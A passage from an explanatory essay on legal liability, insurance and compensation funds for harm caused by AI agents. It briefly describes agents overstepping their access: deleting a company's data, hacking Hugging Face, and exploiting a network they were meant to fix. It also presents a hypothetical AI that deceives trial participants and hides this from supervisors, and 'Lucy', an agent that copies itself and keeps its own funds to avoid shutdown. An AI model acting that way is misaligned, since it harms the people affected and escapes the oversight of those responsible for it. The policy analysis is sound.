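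The company's owner couldn't avoid the problem by running the practice as an individual, because the records would still be professional data. A patient injured because the records vanished might have a claim, since the directive also protects individuals who never used the product.

The company would have to sue for breach of contract or under national tort law. The result could depend on the country. A German appeal court held in 1995 that deleting data damaged the disk that stored it. That ruling helps a firm that owns its server more than one that rents cloud storage. French law has no general rule against compensating purely financial losses, but the company would normally have to prove fault.

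The usual justification for leaving businesses out is that they can negotiate contracts and buy insurance. That is reasonable for a large bank, but a practice with five staff probably accepts the same standard terms as Marta does.

### Why the AI Liability Directive was withdrawn

A second EU law might have helped the physiotherapy company. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, including those by businesses. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, it would also have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. Claimants would still have had to prove the fault, unless the court presumed it because the defendant had refused to disclose evidence.

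The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and did so that October. Some governments and industry groups had argued that the revised Product Liability Directive and the AI Act made the proposal unnecessary. The announcement came as the Commission was promising to simplify rules for businesses. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, blamed lobbying by the technology industry.

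The loss to claimants was limited. The disclosure rule would probably not have helped a European company in PocketOS's position, because coding agents are not normally high-risk. The presumption of causation could have applied to AI systems that are not high-risk, but only if the court considered causation excessively difficult to prove.

### What American courts have decided

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* produced an important early ruling about chatbots. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims proceed. She ruled that the app was a product insofar as the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. She declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution.

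Garcia and several other families agreed in January 2026 to settle with the defendants, who did not disclose the terms. So no court will decide in Garcia's case whether the app was defective, whether it caused her son's death or how much responsibility Google bore. Conway had only decided whether the claims could continue if Garcia's allegations were true. Other judges can follow Conway's reasoning about products but do not have to.

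*Raine v. OpenAI*, which Adam Raine's parents filed in San Francisco in August 2025 over his death, raises the question of causation more directly. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and they claim defective design, inadequate warnings and negligence. OpenAI denies that it caused his death, and argues that he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The case was still pending in 2026. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold others liable for a suicide, so a ruling for the parents could help other families, even those with different evidence.

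In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury held Tesla partly responsible for a crash involving Autopilot, its system for partly automated driving. The driver of a Model S was using Autopilot in Florida in 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car drove through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, the jury found that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn of its dangers. It assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

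A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has said it will appeal. If the verdict stands on appeal, it will show that a company can be liable for its software even when the person supervising it was mostly to blame. That would matter for AI agents, because developers often expect users to check what the agents do.

*Benavides* also shows the importance of records. The claimants' lawyers had trouble obtaining the car's crash data, so they hired a specialist who recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding the data. Someone harmed by a cloud-based agent would have no computer to examine and would have to rely on the company to preserve the evidence.

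State governments have started to sue too. By June 2026, Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI for product liability and negligence, PYMNTS reports. Such claims can allege that an AI system was defectively designed, lacked adequate safeguards or came without proper warnings. Filing the suit does not establish that OpenAI broke the law. Even if Florida wins, OpenAI may have to pay penalties and change its products rather than compensate injured people. But documents made public in the case could help those people with their own claims.

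### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, allows civil claims as well as prosecutions. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that the act is harder to apply when software chose to break in. Another law firm, Ballard Spahr (2026), notes that one of the act's offences already covers recklessness. However, this applies only to the damage, and the defendant must still have intended to enter the computer without permission.

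Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy responded by announcing the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. The bill has not become law, and reports from the week of the announcement differ on whether it had been introduced. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as introduced, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, refers to plans to introduce it.

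The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. It sets separate standards for operators, who run an agent, and developers:

- An operator would be liable for knowing that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking.
- A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

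Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims, and state attorneys general could take action alongside the federal government.

Hawley described the plan as liability for reckless design and reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But "should have known" is closer to ordinary negligence than to recklessness. After the disclosures of 2026, the developer of a leading model could hardly argue that it had no reason to suspect its agents could hack, so the dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable.

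How much the bill would help victims depends largely on how it fits with the existing act. At present, a person or company that suffers damage or loss can sue, usually only if it lost at least $5,000 within a year. It can claim what it spent on investigating an intrusion and restoring data, as well as income lost while its service was down, which would suit a victim like Hugging Face. But the act bars private claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. Unless the bill overrides that bar, developers could use it to block the claims that victims would want to bring.

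According to LaCasse, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, proposed to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that consumers should have an explicit right to sue both developers and deployers for losses from an AI agent's cyberattack.

The bill would not help people harmed by bad advice or a mistaken purchase. PocketOS might also struggle to use it, because its agent used the company's own access token and a defendant could argue that no hacking took place. But it can be hard to decide whose permission an agent needs. In March 2026, a federal court ordered the AI company Perplexity to stop its shopping agent from logging into customers' Amazon accounts. Amazon had not agreed to the logins, although the customers had. PYMNTS reports that Perplexity's appeal was pending in June. If Amazon wins, a website's owner will have a strong claim against an outside agent even when a user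 gave it permission.

### Caps, arbitration and indemnities

A contract may limit how much a customer can recover, even if their claim would succeed under general law. OpenAI's consumer terms from December 2024 limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms had a similar cap based on six months of payments. If the physiotherapy company had paid €600 for its agent over the year and its contract had a 12-month cap, it could recover at most €600 of its €30,000 loss.

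OpenAI's terms also required most US customers to use arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute, and to give up class actions. New customers had 30 days to opt out. Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper than a trial, but it is usually private, so other victims may learn nothing from it. Without class actions, many small claims are not worth bringing.

A mother from Texas told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Character.AI had tried to force her into arbitration over harm to her son. She said the company relied on terms that her son had accepted at 15 and that capped its liability at $100. The company denied offering her $100 or claiming that its liability was limited to that amount.

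Courts do not enforce every such term. California's Supreme Court ruled in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) that a contract cannot limit damages for deliberately causing injury. In the EU, a contract cannot limit an injured person's claim under the Product Liability Directive, and consumers can challenge unfair terms more generally. Businesses usually get less protection than consumers.

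Strangers have one advantage over customers because they never accepted the terms. A hospital or shop that someone else's agent enters must still prove its case, but the $100 cap does not limit the compensation it can win.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. OpenAI's 2024 terms required business users to indemnify it against certain claims by outsiders. If such a user's agent harmed a stranger, the stranger could still sue OpenAI, but OpenAI might then make the user cover the loss, even if the user was a small business with little money and no control over the model. A developer can also indemnify its customers, for example against copyright claims.

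In a statement to US senators published by the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold (2023) recommended limits on powerful developers' use of indemnities and asked Congress to let a victim recover the whole loss from any company that shares responsibility. The contents list of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* includes a section on "unconscionable liability limitations".

### Should liability depend on fault?

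In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for these claims if reasonable care cannot remove the danger to outsiders. Under strict liability, the developer or deployer would pay for the harm no matter how careful it had been.

Suppose an agent does a million jobs a year and wrongly deletes data in 100 of them, causing a €5,000 loss each time. A confirmation step would cost the developer €100,000 a year and cut the deletions to 20, preventing €400,000 of losses. A developer that left it out would probably be negligent. If the developer includes the step, the 20 remaining victims get nothing under negligence but €5,000 each under strict liability.

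The developer has good reason to add the confirmation step under either rule. But suppose it then makes a profit of €80,000 a year from the agent, while the agent costs other people €100,000 a year. Under negligence, the developer has no financial reason to stop. Under strict liability, it would lose €20,000 a year unless it raised its prices, found a cheaper precaution or used the agent less. The economist Steven Shavell made the general argument in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that negligence encourages companies to be careful but does not make them consider how often to carry on a risky activity.

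Strict liability also avoids the hardest questions of proof. Claimants do not need to know what tests the developer ran or what it should have foreseen, which is a great advantage when they have no access to its records. They still have to find the right company and prove that its agent caused the loss. Under the EU directive's version of strict liability, they must also prove a defect.

The main arguments for a negligence rule are that control over an agent is shared and that strict liability could discourage useful activity. A developer may be unable to do much to stop a deployer from giving an agent every password the deployer has, and making the developer pay would weaken the deployer's reason to be careful. Small developers might leave the market because they could not insure against rare but very large claims. If victims knew they would always receive full compensation, some might stop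 keeping backups. Strict liability can address some of these problems by reducing payments to careless victims, as the directive does.

US politicians have begun to propose different liability rules. Ohm recommended strict liability for serious physical injury or death from AI-related cyber incidents, which would not help a business that lost its data. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build", as Stanciuc reports. That guarantee is weaker because the law allows creators to avoid liability by showing that they were careful.

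The arguments for strict liability are strongest when the victim is a stranger, who did not choose the agent, could not set its permissions and gains nothing from its use. They are weaker when the victim is a large company that configured the agent and could have negotiated its contract. A law could make developers and deployers strictly liable to strangers and consumers, and let those companies divide the cost according to fault. It would also need to cover purely financial losses, at least for those directly affected. The car rental businesses could then claim for their losses that weekend without proving what PocketOS, Cursor or Anthropic should have foreseen.

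## Who pays when the company cannot, or when no owner is found?

Strict liability would give the car rental businesses a stronger claim, but a claim is worth no more than the defendant can pay. A person or company is judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay the damages a court would award. One bad accident could make a start-up that sells agents judgment-proof, and a catastrophe could do the same to even a large developer. If nobody can find an agent's owner, there is no defendant.

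### Why a judgment-proof company takes too little care

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that limited assets affect safety as well as compensation. Someone who owns $30,000 would lose the same amount to a $100,000 judgment as to a $30,000 one. They may therefore take risks they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm, and spend too little on preventing it.

Suppose an AI developer is worth $1 billion, and each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its agents will cause $50 billion of harm. A precaution that costs $10 million a year would halve that chance.

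| | For society | For the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $50 billion | $1 billion, all it has |
| Expected loss per year | $50 million | $1 million |
| Saving from the precaution | $25 million | $0.5 million |
| Result after paying $10 million | Gain of $15 million | Loss of $9.5 million |

A developer that cares only about money will decline the precaution, although it would save society more than twice its cost.

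In Shavell's model, this problem is less severe under a negligence rule, because a careful company owes nothing if harm occurs. Under strict liability, care only lowers the chance that the company will have to pay. In the example, the developer would need about $20 billion in assets before it had a financial reason to buy the precaution under strict liability, but only about $10 billion under negligence. The negligence figure assumes that a court would know about the precaution and expect the developer to take it. If a company's assets are small compared with the harm it could cause, neither rule is enough to make it careful.

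The developer also has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Full cover priced at the expected harm would cost $50 million a year, and $49 million of that would pay for losses its victims would otherwise bear.

### Compulsory insurance

Many countries require drivers to have insurance, and a law could require the same of AI developers or deployers. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a person who owns $100,000 and has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, their expected liability is $1,000. If they have to buy $500,000 of cover, they pay a premium of about $5,000, which is closer to the $10,000 of harm they can be expected to cause.

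If the developer in the example had to buy full insurance, it would spend the $10 million on the precaution, because doing so would cut its premium from $50 million to $25 million. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, suggests requiring more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could then deploy a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough capital instead.

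All this depends on the insurer being able to tell whether a customer is careful. If it can't, it has to charge careful and careless customers the same, and insurance may then make customers less careful than they would be without it. Shavell concludes that in this case it may be better to require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. An insurer could easily check whether an agent asks for confirmation before deleting files, but it would struggle to judge whether a new training method had made the agent less likely to use a password it found by chance.

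Compulsory insurance can also stop people who can't afford the premium from carrying out worthwhile activities. Shavell therefore finds that it may be best to require less than full cover, which would leave some victims of the worst accidents unpaid.

Insurers might not sell enough cover. The global cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025, according to a Munich Re estimate in Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). A single $50 billion claim would be more than three times that.

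When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned prospective investors that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that the filing also states that the company's current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Companies list many unlikely dangers in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors, so the warning is not a forecast.

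*Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* (Criddle and Harris, 2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle large claims. A small developer may not have investors who could cover such claims.

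### What insurers cover now

Few older insurance policies mention AI. Insurers call a risk "silent" if a policy neither includes nor excludes it, and customers may not learn whether they are covered until they make a claim. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) reports an estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in conventional policies. The estimate comes from a study by AIUC, which sells insurance for AI agents and would gain customers if businesses doubted their existing cover.

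Some insurers are removing doubt about coverage by excluding AI. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked US state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, and regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for several other kinds of policy, including those that cover professional mistakes.

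Most cyber insurers, by contrast, are clarifying how their policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal. QBE, for example, still covers losses if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident.

AI exclusions in general liability policies matter more to injured outsiders than cyber cover does. A business relies on general liability insurance to pay other people for injuries and damaged property. Much of cyber insurance pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as lost income and the cost of restoring systems. A shop with a good cyber policy and an AI exclusion in its general policy might recover what it lost through an agent's mistake but have no money to pay a person the agent injured.

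Even a cyber policy may not cover an agent that misuses access it already had. Most policies require a security event, such as a break-in. Claims Journal gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix weaknesses. The agent exploits one of them and exposes private data, but there is no outside attacker and perhaps no unauthorised access at the start. PocketOS might have had a similar dispute with an insurer, because its agent used the company's own token. Some insurers may also decide that cyber insurance does not cover a costly decision by an agent that worked as designed.

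Specialist policies fill some of these gaps. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured companies against AI models that perform worse than promised, and Armilla covers losses from false answers and other AI failures. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, including 14 products or add-ons that expressly cover some AI losses. It relies mainly on insurers' public statements and counts a threat as covered if a product page names it. The contracts may be narrower, so the paper probably overstates the cover customers would get when they claim.

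Leung and colleagues argue that the hardest risk for private insurers is that many customers depend on the same few models. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are unrelated, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year, totaling around $10 million. If they all come from a fault in one shared model, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in the year the fault appears. The average yearly loss is the same, but an insurer that collected $10 million a year could not pay the $1 billion.

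金融界's *英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理"失控"而引发的数百万美元索赔* (2026) cites a Financial Times report from that October that insurers were preparing for claims worth millions of dollars over agents that had escaped their makers' control. Insurers and their lawyers were studying whether they would have to pay if incidents such as the Hugging Face intrusion led to lawsuits. Insurance executives worried that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other AI leaders might be sued over their models' behaviour, and that directors' and officers' insurance would have to pay. Such payments would not necessarily help the victims, because shareholders bring many of the claims under these policies. Claims in the millions are also far below the scale that Anthropic warns about in its filing.

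### Charging for near misses

Weil's main proposal is to make companies pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests the outcome could easily have been much worse, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That is an expected loss of $2 billion, which would be split among the participants, giving each $20 million on top of the $100,000.

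Such an award would be hard to win under current US law. Courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they are reluctant to approve sums many times larger than the actual loss. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the loss. Weil accepts this but argues that state courts or lawmakers could change the rules.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that the method would make companies safer, because juries' estimates of catastrophic risk would vary widely and a company might find it cheaper to hire better lawyers than to improve its models. Weil replies that every safety policy depends on an estimate of the risk, even if only implicitly, and that a jury would at least have seen how the system failed.

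The proposal also fails if near misses are rare, as Weil acknowledges. Suppose the developer in the earlier example had a revealing small accident every year. A court could charge it $50 million each time, and the developer would have good reason to buy the precaution. If such accidents happened once in ten years, each award would have to be $500 million to have the same effect. If they happened once in a hundred years, each award would have to be $5 billion, which the developer could not pay.

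Punitive damages also leave no money for the victims of a later catastrophe. The trial participants would receive far more than they lost, and the people harmed later would still be unable to collect from the bankrupt company. Some US states take a share of punitive damages, and a law could place that share in a reserve for later victims.

### Sharing the bill across the industry

Nuclear power offers a model for sharing the cost of a disaster. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large reactor must buy private insurance, and since 2024 the required coverage has been $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all such reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. The two layers provide about $16 billion, and the act limits the operators' liability to that amount. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers advanced living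 expenses to evacuated families and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

The act gives victims a ready source of money, but it leaves the largest losses to the public. A $16 billion pool would cover less than a third of the damage from the $50 billion accident. Weil thinks limiting liability this way would be a mistake for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so their developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

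A proposal published by Lawfare, a website on law and security, would make leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that exceeded the responsible company's means. It is modeled on the associations through which US insurers help pay the claims of an insurer that fails. Each company would have a reason to watch its rivals, since it could have to pay for a disaster they caused.

The size of the pool would limit both compensation and care. If ten developers worth $1 billion each shared liability for the $50 billion accident, they could pay at most $10 billion. The precaution would save them only $5 million a year in total, so they would not insist on it. It would be worth buying only if the members together had more than $20 billion at stake. A disaster large enough to use up the pool could also bankrupt every member, including the careful ones.

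Trout proposes that the government cover the largest risks and charge developers for it. Every developer above a certain scale would have to join and pay a fee for each training run, based on how dangerous experts thought the model was. By contrast, the fees nuclear operators paid for government cover depended only on a plant's maximum power, so they could not lower them by running the plant more safely.

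The government would set the AI fees by surveying experts, including developers. Developers would want to understate the risk, so Trout suggests paying respondents through a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an estimate, predicts what the others will answer, and earns more if their own answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, respondents earn the most by answering honestly, as long as most of the others do too. The government could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing and that companies could undermine it by colluding. No government could compensate anyone after a disaster that destroyed society.

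### A no-fault fund

A no-fault fund pays people for a particular kind of injury, whether or not anyone was careless. The US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program has worked this way since 1988. A tax on vaccines pays for it, at 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against. An official table lists injuries and how soon after vaccination they must appear. If a claimant's injury matches the table, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless there is evidence of another cause.

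By 2025, the programme had found about 12,000 claims eligible and paid out more than $5 billion, including lawyers' fees. The law sets a 240-day target for decisions, but in 2014 the US Government Accountability Office reported that most claims filed since 1999 had taken several years. People whose injuries are not in the table have to prove what caused them, which can be as hard as in court. Congress also capped compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000 in 1986 and did not link the cap to inflation.

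A fund for AI agents could start with harms that are easy to verify, such as deleted data or an unauthorised payment that appears in the agent's log. That would suit small claims like the lamp seller's. Many other harms would be harder to list, because agents can do far more than vaccines can.

The main drawback of an equal levy is that it rewards carelessness. Suppose ten developers of the same size split the cost of a fund equally, and one of them runs the agent that does a million jobs a year, with a confirmation step that costs €100,000 and prevents €400,000 of losses. If that developer drops the step, it saves €100,000 and pays only €40,000 of the extra claims. The fund could charge more to developers whose agents cause more claims, but it would then have to establish whose agent caused each claim.

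### When nobody can find the owner

An agent may have no owner, or it may have one whom nobody can identify. Nobody could identify the owner behind the Hugging Face intrusion for a few days, until OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models.

Nobody has documented a case in which no owner could be found. Lopez describes a hypothetical agent called Lucy that copies itself to a rented server and keeps cryptocurrency in a wallet that only it controls. Lopez says no such system is known to exist, although current technology would allow one.

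When either kind of agent causes harm, the first step should be to look for a person behind it. Even Lucy would need a server to run on, and the company renting it out could cut Lucy off and might have records of who first opened an account. If the agent runs on a commercial model, the developer may be able to match its requests to a customer. Agent identifiers would make the owner easier to trace where owners use them, but an agent running a downloaded model on its own rented computer might leave few records. Shutting the agent down would stop the harm but would not compensate anyone.

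A fund could compensate victims when no owner is found. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers, and motor insurers fund it through a levy. A similar fund for AI could collect from developers and cloud companies.

Such a fund would also be hard to protect from fraud. The Motor Insurers' Bureau restricts claims for property damage when nobody can identify the vehicle, because such claims are easy to fake. Most losses from an unknown agent would be similarly easy to fake. A company could delete its own files by mistake and blame an agent that had vanished. The fund would need evidence that the claimant could not easily have invented, such as a cloud provider's record of the intrusion.

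Some companies would object to paying for agents they did not build. Honest drivers accept a similar burden when they ultimately pay for those who flee, but motor insurance is compulsory, so the levy that funds this reaches nearly everyone who drives legally. Without compulsory insurance for agents, lawmakers would have to decide whom to charge, and developers of free, downloadable models might have no revenue to pay with.

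### Could an agent pay for itself?

Another possibility is to let agents own money and make them liable for the harm they cause. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who also worked on the proposal for AI-run corporations with human owners, argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that advanced AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue. They mainly want to prevent conflict, rather than compensate people for harm. They use game theory to argue that humans and AI systems with incompatible goals might each try to disable the other first, and that being able to trade would give both a reason to remain peaceful.

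Property could also help with repair, because victims could claim an agent's assets. Lopez favours an "AI credit system" and doesn't want to wait for philosophers to settle whether AI systems are conscious. Banks and websites could refuse to deal with agents whose credit records showed unpaid debts. That might make an agent more careful if it needed their services, but it would not compensate anyone it had already harmed.

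The Law Commission's concern that developers might use such agents as shields from liability is serious. Suppose a company gives an agent $10,000, makes it legally responsible for its own actions, and lets it do work that could cause $1 million of harm. The company keeps the profits, and a victim can recover at most $10,000. The company would have created a judgment-proof defendant on purpose, much as some businesses put risky work into subsidiaries with few assets.

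A law could reduce this danger by requiring the agent to hold a minimum amount of money or carry insurance, and by keeping its developer and deployer liable for anything it could not pay. Giving the agent legal personality would then leave victims no worse off, but it would help them little, because the money would still come from the same companies and their insurers.

Legal personality would make the most difference for an agent like Lucy, which has its own money and no human behind it. But a court could not easily collect from a wallet that only Lucy controls. Registering as a legal person would also make Lucy easier to sue, so an agent trying to avoid being shut down would have little reason to register unless it needed a service that required it, such as a bank account. Until someone finds such an agent, victims are more likely to get money from a fund than from the agent.
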